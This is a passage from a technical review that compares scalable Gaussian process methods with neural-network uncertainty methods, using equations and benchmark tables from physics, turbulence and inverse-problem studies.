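| 1, where there are none | 0.80 | 0.016 |

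The correlation between $f(0)$ and $f(1)$ is 0.61, so even knowing $f(0)$ exactly would leave most of the variance in $f(1)$ unexplained. But the approximation treats every measurement as a noisy reading of $0.61u$, so under it a hundred measurements would determine $u$ closely.

An optimiser would normally move this inducing point to the data. But Wenger, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*, warn that with many input variables some inducing points are likely to end up far from any observation, and that the method can be overconfident near those points. They also find that the method tends to overestimate the noise, which smooths away real detail. This is partly because the training objective penalises the prior variance that the inducing points cannot reproduce, divided by $2\sigma^2$, so a larger noise estimate makes the penalty smaller.

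### Solving the full system faster

Iterative solvers keep all the data and avoid the factorisation. The standard one, conjugate gradients, improves an approximate solution step by step. Each step multiplies $A$ by a vector, which takes about $2n^2$ operations. For a million observations, 100 steps take $2\times10^{14}$ operations, about 1,700 times fewer than Cholesky. The program can recompute $A$ in blocks instead of storing it. Zhao and Sarin (2025) note in *nuGPR* that matrix-vector multiplications also suit GPUs better than factorisation. Conjugate gradients needs more steps when the noise is small and many inputs lie close together, because $A$ is then nearly singular.

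One solution gives the mean everywhere, but each error bar needs a solution of its own. It is often cheaper to draw sample functions from the posterior. The program draws a function $f$ from the prior and noise $\zeta$, and then corrects the draw:

$$f_{\text{post}}(x) = f(x) + k(x,X)\,A^{-1}\big(y - f(X) - \zeta\big).$$

The spread of 64 such samples estimates the standard deviation to within about 9%. If one instead computes an error bar directly with conjugate gradients starting from zero, stopping early makes the error bar too wide, never too narrow.

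Rathore and colleagues reduce the computation per step, so that it grows in proportion to $n$ instead of $n^2$. Their algorithm picks a random block of $b$ observations, approximately solves the smaller system for that block, and updates the overall solution. They ran it on a taxi dataset with 331 million observations, in blocks of 165,000, and four GPUs were 3.4 times as fast as one. They also prove that the most important components of the solution for the posterior mean converge first, but the proof doesn't cover the error bar.

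Another route is to choose a kernel that is exactly zero for many pairs of inputs, so that most of the matrix entries are zero. Noack, Risser and colleagues (2025) do this in *gp2Scale* with kernels whose range can vary across the input space. They applied an exact GP to 10 million temperature measurements from across the United States, using 1,024 GPUs. One step of sampling the hyperparameters took 477 seconds, and they estimate that a complete run would take about a week, or some 170,000 GPU-hours. The root-mean-square error was 2.851, compared with 2.860 for the neighbour-based approximation described next and 5.90 for inducing points. They scored only the predictions on this dataset, not the error bars, so the run shows that an exact GP is possible at this size but not whether its error bars are better.

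A smaller test on 20,000 points of US topography did score the whole predictive distribution, using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better. The new method scored 64, the neighbour-based approximation 78 and inducing points 148. Part of that gain probably comes from the new method's more flexible kernel rather than from its exactness.

### Conditioning on neighbours

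Any joint distribution is a product of conditional ones: the first value, the second given the first, the third given the first two, and so on. Vecchia proposed in 1988 to condition each value on only a few of the earlier ones, usually the nearest:

$$p(v_1,\dots,v_n) \approx \prod_{i=1}^{n} p\big(v_i \mid v_{c(i)}\big),$$

where $c(i)$ lists at most $k$ earlier points. *GraphGP* (2026) gives the cost of sampling as proportional to $nk^3$ in time and $nk^2$ in memory, and the result is exact if every earlier point is included. *Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets* (2026) stresses that the product is still a valid joint Gaussian.

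A simpler variant runs a separate small GP for each prediction, using only the $m$ nearest observations. With a fixed kernel, leaving out observations never lowers the posterior variance, so the error bar is at least as wide as the exact one. It is also the correct error bar given only those $m$ observations. Unlike the full Vecchia product, separate small GPs do not supply the covariances between predictions, which mattered a lot for the silicon crystals.

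Allison, Maciazek and Stephenson (2026), in *The Theory and Practice of Highly Scalable Gaussian Process Regression*, prove that with $m$ fixed and ever more data, the mean squared error on a new measurement approaches

$$\sigma^2\Big(1 + \frac{1}{m}\Big),$$

which for 100 neighbours is 1% above the noise variance. They tested the theory on synthetic datasets of more than $10^{11}$ points. They also prove that the error becomes insensitive to the hyperparameters as the data grow, so a rough estimate is enough for the mean. The same is not true of the error bar. When the neighbours are very close, the predicted variance is almost entirely the estimated noise variance, and a wrong noise estimate makes every error bar wrong. Allison and colleagues therefore rescale the variances with a single factor, fitted on held-out data.

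These methods suit problems with few inputs. If the function is continuous but may have many kinks, the squared error in estimating it from $n$ data points with $d$ inputs falls as $n^{-2/(2+d)}$ at best. Cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times as much data with two inputs and 100,000 times as much with eight. The choice of neighbours also depends on the distance measure. *Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets* rescales every input to the same range, and notes that this may adapt less well when the function varies much faster in some directions than in others.

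### Counting the approximation as uncertainty

An approximate GP normally reports its variance as if the calculation were exact. Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, instead add a term for the computation that nobody did. Their methods compress the $n$ observations into $i$ weighted sums $S^\top y$ and then condition exactly on those sums:

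$$s_i^2(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,S\,(S^\top A S)^{-1}S^\top k(X,x).$$

The sums contain no more information than the data, so for fixed hyperparameters this variance is never below the exact variance. It falls towards that value as $i$ grows.

In the two-point example, processing only the sum of the observations has much the same effect as measuring only their average. The standard deviation at $x=0$ is again 0.45 instead of 0.10. Of the variance of 0.20 there, 0.01 comes from limited data and 0.19 from limited computation. At $x=0.5$ the limited computation adds no uncertainty, because the exact prediction weights both observations equally and so depends only on their sum.

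The original version still needed time proportional to $n^2$. In 2024, Wenger and colleagues made it linear by giving each sum its own block of observations and learning the weights together with the hyperparameters. The comparison with stochastic inducing points was:

| Dataset | Observations | Method | RMSE | NLL, lower is better | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike | 15,642 | Exact GP | 0.006 | −3.47 | 7 min |
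| | | Inducing points | 0.024 | −2.26 | 7 min |
| | | Computation-aware | 0.017 | −2.44 | 15 min |
| Road | 391,387 | Inducing points | 0.277 | 0.15 | 2 h 8 min |
| | | Computation-aware | 0.159 | −0.29 | 2 h 12 min |
| Power | 1,844,352 | Inducing points | 0.029 | −2.10 | 5 h 8 min |
| | | Computation-aware | 0.030 | −2.10 | 4 h 33 min |

On the largest dataset, the two methods predicted equally well, but the computation-aware intervals had coverage closer to the intended 95%. On the smallest dataset, the exact GP was far more accurate than either method and no slower, so approximating a GP with 15,000 observations can lose accuracy without saving time. The guarantee against overconfidence applies only when the approximate and exact GPs have the same hyperparameters, so it does not cover this comparison, in which each method learned its own.

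### When distance stops being informative

More computing power does not help if the kernel measures the wrong kind of similarity. Most standard kernels depend on the distance between two points, and in high dimensions these distances become nearly equal. If each point has $D$ coordinates drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the squared distance between two points has a relative standard deviation of $1.18/\sqrt{D}$. This is 84% in two dimensions, but only 4% in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in a small image. If the length scale gives a typical pair of such random images a correlation of 0.5, about 95% of pairs have correlations between 0.47 and 0.53. When all pairs have nearly the same correlation, a GP can learn little more than the average output.

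Real images are far from random, so the collapse is less complete. Noack and colleagues trained a GP on 60,000 handwritten digits to predict whether a digit is a five. Its predicted probabilities had a mean squared error of 0.018, compared with 0.033 for an inducing-point method and about 0.08 for always predicting the overall frequency of fives.

But the digits are small and centred, and pixel distance is a poor guide to content in images that are not. If an image shows a white vertical line, one pixel wide and 28 high, on a black background, moving the line two pixels sideways changes 56 pixels, while deleting it changes 28. By pixel distance, the image is closer to a blank one than to a shifted copy of itself. The same problem arises with text, because a kernel that counts shared words cannot distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog".

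Giving each input its own length scale lets a GP ignore irrelevant pixels, but it doesn't let the GP recognise a shape wherever it appears in an image. Neural networks learn features that make this possible, and several hybrid methods try to combine such features with a GP's error bars.

### Learning the kernel with a network

With a network $g_w$, the deep kernel mentioned earlier is

$$k(x,x') = k_0\big(g_w(x),\, g_w(x')\big).$$

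The usual training method, deep kernel learning, maximises the marginal likelihood over the weights $w$ and the kernel's other hyperparameters together, so training is non-convex again.

It can also overfit badly, even though the marginal likelihood contains a complexity penalty. The penalty limits the variety of functions that the GP allows for given features, but it does not limit the network's freedom to choose those features. Suppose 100 labels are fair coin flips, recorded as $+1$ or $-1$ and unrelated to their inputs. The right model is pure noise of variance 1, for which the log marginal likelihood is about −142. A flexible enough network can map every input labelled $+1$ to one feature value and every input labelled $-1$ to another, far away. With a noise standard deviation of 0.01, the log marginal likelihood is then about +354, so training strongly favours memorising the labels.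 A new input that maps to either feature value gets a prediction near $+1$ or $-1$ with a standard deviation of 0.01, and that prediction is wrong half the time.

The example is extreme, but the mechanism, called feature collapse, is general. A common remedy is spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances. Designers often combine it with connections that stop distinct inputs from merging. Spectral normalisation makes collapse less likely, but training is still non-convex.

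### A Gaussian process on a trained network

One can also train the network first, freeze it, and fit a GP to what it gets wrong. *A Neural-Mean Vecchia Gaussian Process for Unified Argo Modeling* (2025) combines a network for the mean with a Vecchia GP on ocean measurements. Vendrell-Gallart, Negarandeh and Bostanabad (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Operator Learning*, apply the idea to neural operators. Their method, REEF-GP, has three parts:

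1. Freeze a trained operator and compute its residuals, the differences between the true solution and its predictions.
2. Fit a GP to the residuals, with a kernel that compares both the position in space and the operator's internal features there. Each training step uses a random subset of the points, which can number in the millions.
3. To predict, condition several GPs on random subsets of about 5,000 points, combine their results, and add the combined correction to the operator's output.

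They compared it with a deep ensemble and with a Laplace approximation designed for operators:

| Task | Method | Relative error | NLL, lower is better | CRPS, lower is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow around a wing | Deep ensemble | 1.06% | −3.46 | 0.0029 |
| | Laplace | 1.24% | −3.07 | 0.0039 |
| | REEF-GP | 1.24% | −3.51 | 0.0040 |
| Flow around a car | Deep ensemble | 7.73% | 4.16 | 1.88 |
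| | Laplace | 8.62% | 33.55 | 2.47 |
| | REEF-GP | 8.52% | 2.84 | 2.05 |

The ensemble made more accurate predictions and had the better CRPS on both tasks, while REEF-GP had the better likelihood and needed additional training time equal to only about a tenth of the ensemble's. REEF-GP's likelihood also changed little between the test shapes most and least like the training shapes.

The frozen operator still comes from non-convex training, so another seed would have produced different features and different residuals. The GP estimates how wrong this particular operator is, which is often what an engineer wants to know, but it needs residuals that represent future errors. Residuals on the operator's own training data may be too small, which is also why conformal prediction needs a separate calibration set. REEF-GP also trains two small networks, one to transform the features and one to predict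 the noise.

### Gaussian processes as neurons

Gu (2026), in *GNet*, builds a network out of GPs. In place of a fixed activation function such as ReLU, each neuron has a GP with a single input. With one layer,

$$y(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{d}\sigma_j\, z_j(w_j^\top x) + \varepsilon, \qquad z_j \sim \mathcal{GP}.$$

Single inputs can be sorted, and sorting makes exact calculation fast. Take the kernel $e^{-\beta|x-x'|}$ and suppose we need the products $\sum_j e^{-\beta|x_i-x_j|}v_j$ for all $i$, as conjugate gradients do. The contribution from points up to and including $x_i$ follows from the previous one:

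$$a_i = e^{-\beta(x_i - x_{i-1})}\,a_{i-1} + v_i.$$

One sweep from the left and a similar one from the right compute every product in time proportional to $n$ instead of $n^2$. Smoother Matérn kernels need a few running totals instead of one.

Gu tested GNet on a fluid physics problem with 201 inputs and 95,050 training points. Its normalised error was 0.013 with one layer and 0.012 with two, compared with about 1 for always predicting the average. Every other method tested had an error above 0.030, including a network with three layers of 512 neurons. Fitting the one-layer version, predicting 95,050 test values and computing their error bars took about five minutes in total on a desktop computer. Standard GP packages were too slow or unstable to include in the comparison. On three simpler simulated functions, an exact GP was the most accurate method up to 2,000 points, the largest size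 Gu tried it on. GNet was the most accurate from 8,000 to 64,000 points.

Given the weights $w_j$ and the other parameters, a one-layer GNet is a GP with a closed-form posterior, but finding those parameters is a non-convex problem, which Gu solves with Adam. Gu's bound on the prediction error includes the optimisation error as an added term, much as Bottou and Bousquet's decomposition does, and Gu leaves the size of that term as an open problem. Computing the variance at many inputs takes a lot of computation, so Gu approximates it from a small subset of the data and calibrates the intervals on held-out points. Their coverage was mostly close to 95%, though slightly low on some measured data.

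### Networks trained to imitate Bayesian inference

A prior-fitted network turns the calculation round. Its developers choose a prior over whole datasets, generate a very large number of synthetic ones, and train a single network to predict held-out outputs from the rest of each dataset. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the network's predictive distribution $q$. For given data $\mathcal{D}$ and input $x_*$, its average is

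$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y_*\mid x_*,\mathcal{D})\big] = \text{constant} + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x_*,\mathcal{D})\,\Vert\,q(\cdot\mid x_*,\mathcal{D})\big),$$

which is smallest when $q$ equals the Bayesian predictive distribution $p$. A perfectly trained network would therefore output the integral that has no formula for ordinary networks. The user supplies a dataset and gets predictions without any further training.

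The best-known example is TabPFN, which matched well-tuned GPs on many of the engineering problems described earlier. Johnson and colleagues add that it is quick to set up but slow to query. It reprocesses the whole dataset with each batch of queries, so computation grows as $N_c(N_c + N_q)$ for $N_c$ observations and $N_q$ queries, and it needs a GPU. On five noise-free curves with 20 points each, it tended to treat sharp local features as noise and gave much wider intervals than a GP. This helped near a jump, which the GP's smooth kernel could not represent.

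They also searched for optimal designs with both models, using the predicted means and error bars to choose each new experiment. The GP did better on every problem except one whose outputs covered a very large range. Part of its advantage may come from the search procedure, since the GP's formulas allowed a gradient search for the next experiment, while TabPFN had to choose from 5,000 candidates.

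The developer still has to do non-convex training, but only once. Any error left by that training affects every user's error bars, even though the seed no longer seems to matter because two users with the same model and data can get the same answer. Most users lack the resources to look for such an error by retraining with another seed. The prior is also harder to inspect than a kernel, because it is implicit in the program that generated the synthetic datasets. If a reactor's response is unlike anything that program produces, the interval may have the wrong width, and the user has no length scale to correct.

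## What happens when both are run on the same problem?

The most informative comparisons of networks and GPs use problems with known answers. Guth and colleagues ran one in 2024 using two simulations. The first is the ship-load problem mentioned earlier, whose output is noisy because the waves around the simulated stretch of sea vary at random. The second simulates waves that occasionally build up into extreme peaks, and has no noise. The datasets had 2 to 20 inputs and 25 to 10,000 training runs. The methods included GPs, deep ensembles, mean-field Bayesian networks and dropout networks.

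To judge the error bars, Guth and colleagues divide each error by its stated standard deviation:

$$r = \frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

If the errors are Gaussian and the error bars have the right size, the normalised residuals follow a standard Gaussian. Checking for this tests calibration but not sharpness, so the comparison also includes the size of the stated uncertainties.

They regarded exact GPs as impractical above about 1,000 training runs and expected them to perform poorly with more than about five inputs. Both limits now look too low. The turbulence study described below fitted an exact GP to 80,000 points, and Gu's network of GPs handled 201 inputs.

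### Reconstructing a known proton

The triplet distribution is the difference between the proton's up-quark and down-quark distributions, antiquarks included. Physicists can isolate it by subtracting deuteron measurements from proton measurements. A deuteron is a proton bound to a neutron, and up and down quarks swap roles in the neutron, so the triplet cancels out of the deuteron measurements. The difference between the measurements depends linearly on the triplet distribution alone, so the GP formula for indirect measurements applies exactly.

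*Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* uses this problem for a closure test. The team took the triplet distribution from an existing fit as the truth and calculated the 248 values that perfect measurements would give. A real experiment supplied only the positions of the measurements, at momentum fractions $x$ from about 0.07 to 0.75, and the covariance matrix of their errors. Networks can then train on any of three levels of data:

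- Level 0 is the exact calculated values.
- Level 1 adds one random draw of the measurement errors. Every network sees the same noisy dataset, as it would with a real experiment.
- Level 2 adds a further draw to the Level 1 data for each network, so that no two networks see the same values.

Suppose the data were a single measurement of 11.2, where the true value is 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Networks trained on Level 1 would all output 11.2, with an error of 1.2 and no spread. Networks trained on Level 2 would scatter around 11.2 with a standard deviation of 1, which is a sensible error bar for an error of 1.2.

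The normalised bias extends the normalised residual to all 248 predictions at once:

$$R_b = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\,(\bar g - y^*)^\top C^{+}(\bar g - y^*)}.$$

Here $\bar g$ holds the average predictions, $y^*$ the exact values and $C$ the covariance matrix of the predictions. The predictions are so strongly correlated that $m$ combinations of them account for 99.9% of the variance, where $m$ is between 4 and 19 depending on the method. $C^+$ is the inverse of $C$ restricted to those combinations. For a single prediction, the score is the error divided by the stated standard deviation, which is 1.2 in the example. The ideal score is about 1, and a higher score means the error bars are too narrow.

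Each ensemble had 100 networks, each with three layers of 32 neurons. The GPs used sampled hyperparameters instead of fixed ones. The last two rows of the table come from a GP whose prior mean is a single network's output and whose kernel is that network's NTK.

| Method | Normalised bias | Expected scatter around 1 | Score if correlations are ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks differing only in seed (Level 1) | 2.84 | 0.21 | 3.13 |
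| Networks refitted to noisy copies (Level 2) | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| GP, squared-exponential kernel | 1.08 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| GP, Gibbs kernel (length scale varies with $x$) | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| GP, Matérn kernel, $\nu = 0.5$ | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| GP, Matérn kernel, $\nu = 1.5$ | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| GP, Matérn kernel, $\nu = 2.5$ | 1.15 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| NTK before training | 9.51 | 0.35 | 7.86 |
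| NTK after training | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.67 |

The score of 2.84 is expected because all 100 networks fitted the same noisy measurements and so shared the resulting error. Refitting each network to its own noisy copy of the measurements adds the missing part of the variance and lowers the score to 0.74. The GPs don't need refitting because their formula directly includes the covariance matrix of the measurement errors.

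The roughest Matérn GP and the trained NTK score just below the range expected from correct error bars, so their error bars may be slightly too wide. The scores of the other GPs and the refitted networks are all compatible with correct error bars.

That is a weak statement, because every score comes from a single draw of the noise. A perfectly calibrated method's score still scatters around 1, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{2m}$ for $m$ combinations. With seven combinations, any score from 0.49 to 1.51 is unremarkable. The squared-exponential GP's score uses only four, so if its error bars were half the correct width, a score of 1.08 or lower would still occur about 12% of the time. Repeating the test with 100 independent draws and averaging the scores would reduce this score's scatter from 0.35 to 0.035. The team leaves this for future work.

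The right-hand column has the same weakness, because correlated errors can all be small by luck. The squared-exponential GP's error bars look more than twice too wide when each is judged separately. But if the error bars were the right width and the errors were perfectly correlated, the score would be the absolute value of a single standard Gaussian draw, which is below 0.38 about 30% of the time.

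### Below the last measurement

Physicists also need the distribution at values of $x$ far below 0.07, where this experiment has no data. There the GPs' error bars were too narrow to include the truth, and the cause is an assumption that the team built into them. Every GP in the table has the form

$$f(x) = x^\alpha(1-x)^\beta\,h(x),$$

where $f$ is the triplet distribution multiplied by $x$, and $h$ is a GP with one of the listed kernels. The factor in front forces $f$ to zero at both ends, as physics requires, but it does the same to the error bar. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 3$, the prior standard deviation at $x = 0.001$ is 56 times smaller than at $x = 0.07$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it would be only about 7 times smaller.

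Theory suggests that $f$ should fall roughly as the square root of $x$. Fitting $\alpha$ along with the GPs' other hyperparameters gave a value near 1, close to the upper limit of 1.1 that the team had allowed. The estimate came from measurements above $x = 0.07$, but it fixed the shape of the function far below them. If a function that falls as the square root of $x$ and one that falls in proportion to $x$ agree at $x = 0.07$, the first is more than eight times as large at $x = 0.001$.

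Without the factor, the kernels gave visibly different results, and none fully reproduced the peak of the distribution, even where there were data. With it, the squared-exponential GP came closest to the truth of all the representative methods. The assumption built into the factor improved the fit inside the data range but made the error bars misleading outside it.

The refitted networks also used the factor, with $\alpha$ starting at 1 and hardly changing during training, but their error bars still grew enough below $x = 0.07$ to include the truth. This favours the ensemble, although its error bar at small $x$ also changes substantially with $\alpha$.

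The team then tested the extrapolation on simulated data for HERA, an electron–proton collider whose measurements reach much lower $x$. They swapped each reconstructed triplet into the predictions for 159 of these measurements and calculated how much the fit deteriorated, in units of its expected random variation. The NTK from before training clearly failed, with a shift of 5.0. The shift was 0.9 for the refitted networks, 0.5 for the trained NTK and almost zero for the squared-exponential GP. But the triplet contributes little to these measurements, so a GP can pass this test even if its error bars miss the true triplet at small $x$.

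### Copying a turbulence formula

*Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods on a problem with far more data and no noise. Most flow simulations are too coarse to follow every eddy, so they rely on a turbulence closure, a model that estimates the eddies' effect from quantities the simulation does track. Grogan and colleagues trained surrogates to copy an existing closure formula that has three outputs and two inputs, which measure how fast the fluid deforms and rotates. They used 80,000 training points and a grid of 490,000 test points.

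Each network had 963 weights, and the ensemble had 40 members. The exact GP had a squared-exponential kernel, and the approximate one had a Matérn kernel and 1,000 inducing points. In the table, the miscalibration area measures the gap between stated and actual coverage over all levels, from 0 (perfect) to 0.5 (worst). The NLL is the average per test point.

| Method, trained on the full range | Error (RMSE) | Miscalibration area | NLL, lower is better |
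|---|---|---|---|
| Exact GP | 0.00002 | 0.40 | −21.9 |
| Approximate GP | 0.00168 | 0.34 | −12.5 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.00046 | 0.10 | −21.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.00085 | 0.14 | −18.9 |
| Variational network | 0.00088 | 0.13 | −17.2 |

The exact GP's error was about 21 times smaller than the ensemble's, but its calibration was the worst of all. Its NLL implies a typical predicted standard deviation of about 0.0003, more than ten times its actual error, so its error bars were far too wide. The excess width hardly matters in practice for outputs between −1 and 1. The approximate GP was also poorly calibrated, and it was less accurate than a single ordinary network, whose error was 0.00059.

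The closure formula solves a cubic equation and uses different expressions depending on the sign of a quantity $D$. Grogan and colleagues retrained every method only on inputs with $D \ge 0$, and again only on those with $D \le 0$. The surrogates then had to extrapolate into a region where a different expression applies.

| Method | RMSE, trained on $D \ge 0$ | Miscalibration area | NLL | RMSE, trained on $D \le 0$ | Miscalibration area | NLL |
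|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact GP | 0.018 | 0.36 | −7.3 | 0.028 | 0.29 | −9.1 |
| Approximate GP | 0.021 | 0.29 | −8.4 | 0.059 | 0.14 | 18.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.038 | 0.14 | −12.0 | 0.041 | 0.12 | −11.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.043 | 0.49 | 2,396 | 0.059 | 0.44 | 46,143 |
| Variational network | 0.028 | 0.11 | −5.6 | 0.082 | 0.13 | −4.0 |

Errors rose by factors of 12 to about 1,300. The exact GP was still the most accurate, but its advantage over the ensemble shrank from a factor of 21 to about 2 in one case and 1.5 in the other. The ensemble had the best NLL in both cases, and Grogan and colleagues conclude that the ensemble gives the best uncertainty estimates overall.

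The table supports that conclusion less firmly than it seems to. Its scores apparently cover the whole test grid, including the training range, so they do not assess the error bars outside that range separately. The exact GP's error bars were already much too wide inside the range, which may account for some of its poor calibration in the table. Grogan and colleagues also mapped the error and uncertainty at every input. When the methods were trained on $D \ge 0$, the maps show that the ensemble was overconfident outside the training range, while both GPs gave more robust error bars there.

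The variational network came third in accuracy when trained on one region and last when trained on the other. Grogan and colleagues suspect that the third-place result came from a lucky starting point. The ensemble averages over 40 starting points, so luck affects it less.

Dropout did worst because its error bars were very small, and much of this was due to the dropout rate, which was set to 0.1%. At that rate, about 94% of passes through a network with 60 hidden neurons switch off no neuron, so they give identical predictions. Guth and colleagues found that raising the dropout rate in their ship problem brought the normalised residuals closer to a standard Gaussian.

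Grogan and colleagues say the exact GP needs much more computation than the networks but give no run times. The operation counts in the previous section allow a rough estimate. With 80,000 points, the covariance matrix takes up 51 gigabytes, and a single factorisation takes about $1.7\times10^{14}$ operations. Training all 40 small networks for 1,000 passes through the data takes about $1.8\times10^{13}$ operations, so the ensemble would need roughly a tenth of the computation of one factorisation, and fitting a GP usually requires many factorisations. Iterative solvers would narrow the gap.

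### Surrogates inside an inverse problem

In an inverse problem, the surrogate may have to run millions of times, so prediction speed matters more than it did in the turbulence study. Jimenez-Beltran and colleagues compared DeepGaLA, their network whose error bars come from a last-layer Laplace approximation, with the GP that Bai and colleagues designed for linear PDEs. They tested both on a one-dimensional equation and on a two-dimensional equation of the kind that describes flow through porous rock. Each equation had between two and five unknown parameters, which had to be inferred from six noisy measurements of the solution.

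The GP surrogate has the equation built into its kernel and also learns from complete solutions, each of which takes a solver run. The network surrogate trains without solver runs, using a loss that penalises violations of the equation at sampled points. Training size is therefore the number of solutions for the GP and the number of sampled points for the network. The acceptance rate comes from the check against an accurate solver described earlier, and higher is better.

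| Equation | Unknown parameters | Training size (GP / network) | Error (GP / network) | Acceptance (GP / network) | Milliseconds per evaluation (GP / network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional | 2 | 75 / 7,000 | 0.0003 / 0.0003 | 99% / 99% | 0.23 / 0.22 |
| | 3 | 100 / 5,000 | 0.0007 / 0.0009 | 97% / 96% | 0.24 / 0.22 |
| | 4 | 160 / 9,000 | 0.0015 / 0.0012 | 93% / 95% | 0.27 / 0.22 |
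| | 5 | 200 / 9,000 | 0.0046 / 0.0035 | 87% / 88% | 0.26 / 0.22 |
| Two-dimensional | 2 | 150 / 2,000 | 0.046 / 0.046 | 99% / 99% | 0.27 / 0.23 |
| | 3 | 150 / 2,000 | 0.037 / 0.037 | 96% / 96% | 0.27 / 0.23 |
| | 4 | 150 / 2,000 | 0.034 / 0.034 | 95% / 95% | 0.26 / 0.23 |
| | 5 | 170 / 5,000 | 0.031 / 0.031 | 86% / 85% | 0.29 / 0.23 |

The two surrogates were about equally accurate in every row, and both became less accurate as the number of parameters grew. The network was slightly faster, taking 0.22 milliseconds per sample compared with the GP's 0.26. Jimenez-Beltran and colleagues drew 2.5 million posterior samples per problem, which takes about nine minutes with the network and eleven with the GP, excluding training. The GP's preparation consists mainly of solver runs, which can be very slow for a complicated simulation, while the network's depends on settings such as the batch size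 and the learning rate.

These results use only the predicted means. When the calculation also uses the error bar, the GP's evaluation time grows with the number of solutions it was trained on, and it needs more solutions as the number of parameters grows. The network's evaluation time stays nearly constant because it depends on the architecture. In the two-dimensional problem, the GP was still faster at comparable acceptance rates, but its time rose steeply with the number of parameters.

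Part of that rise looks avoidable. Jimenez-Beltran and colleagues assume in their operation count that the GP solves its full linear system again for every variance. The matrix does not depend on the new parameter values, so a program could factorise it once and reuse the result. For the one-dimensional problem with 200 solutions, the matrix has 3,600 rows. Factorising it takes about 16 billion operations, but computing the six variances from a stored factorisation takes only about 80 million. The time would still grow with the amount of training data, but much more slowly.

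The study does not directly compare how well the two sets of error bars are calibrated, but the network's error bars were sometimes poor. In the one-dimensional problem with two parameters and 100 training points, the acceptance rate was 71% when the analysis ignored the error bar and 24% when the analysis included it. The actual error was about 0.004, but the error and the stated uncertainty together came to about 3 across the six measurement points, and an error bar that wide hides most of the information in the data. Including the error bar did help when there were even fewer training points.

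The third test problem was a fluid flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations. The GP with the built-in equation does not apply here because these equations are non-linear, and the study did not test any other GP on them. With 320 training points, including the network's error bar raised the acceptance rate from 13% to 34%. With 8,000 points, including it lowered the rate from 67% to 57%. The network can therefore handle an equation that this GP cannot, but a standard GP fitted to solver outputs might have worked too.

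### Keeping the model and changing the assumptions

Many of the differences in these studies come from the likelihood or the prior, and would appear even if everyone used the same kind of model. The triplet study shows this most clearly, because the team also trained one network architecture with three different losses:

- Mean squared error treats every measurement as equally reliable and ignores the known measurement errors.
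- A heteroscedastic loss makes the network learn a separate noise variance for each measurement.
- The $\chi^2$ loss uses the full covariance matrix, including errors that several measurements share.

On the same Level 1 data, the three versions described the measurements about equally well, but their error bars were very different. Mean squared error gave the narrowest ones. The heteroscedastic version gave very wide ones everywhere, because the learned variances absorbed the fluctuations in the data. Its separate variances also cannot represent errors shared between measurements, such as those from a detector that reads 2% too high. The $\chi^2$ loss gave fairly narrow error bars where there were data and wider ones towards small $x$.

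Networks trained on noise-free data gave almost the same result with all three losses, and all three fits missed the truth at small $x$. Since noise cannot explain the error, the team attributes it to the factor $x^\alpha(1-x)^\beta$. In a separate test with the $\chi^2$ loss, changing $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.5 barely affected the fit above $x = 0.07$ but substantially changed both the prediction and the error bar below it. In that lower region, the data are not enough to choose between the two values of $\alpha$, for networks or for GPs.

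The NTK rows are further evidence that the model class matters less than the assumptions. Both are GPs with the same likelihood, data and exact formulas, but the untrained version has the worst score in the table. Its kernel and prior mean come from random weights, and its posterior gives wrong predictions with too little uncertainty. Most of the improvement in the central prediction appeared within the first 100 of the 5,000 training epochs. The trained version's score deserves some caution because that version uses the data twice, once to train the network and again to condition the GP.

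Similar choices affect the other two studies. The exact and approximate GPs in the turbulence study had different kernels, so the inducing points may not explain the whole gap between them. The width of DeepGaLA's error bar depends on two hyperparameters, one of which was set by hand. When Jimenez-Beltran and colleagues estimated both by maximum likelihood, the error bars shrank very quickly, so they set the noise parameter to 1 and estimated only the other.

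Some differences do come from the model class. The exact GP's accuracy on the full turbulence range is probably one, since the function was smooth, noise-free and had only two inputs, which are ideal conditions for a GP. DeepGaLA's constant evaluation time is another.

The methods also differ in where they are most uncertain outside the training data. In the turbulence study with training on $D \le 0$, the largest errors were not at the inputs farthest from the training data. The ensemble's uncertainty tracked these errors better than any other method's, although it was overconfident at the edge of the training region. A GP with a squared-exponential kernel and fixed hyperparameters cannot produce this pattern, because its error bars depend only on where the training inputs lie.
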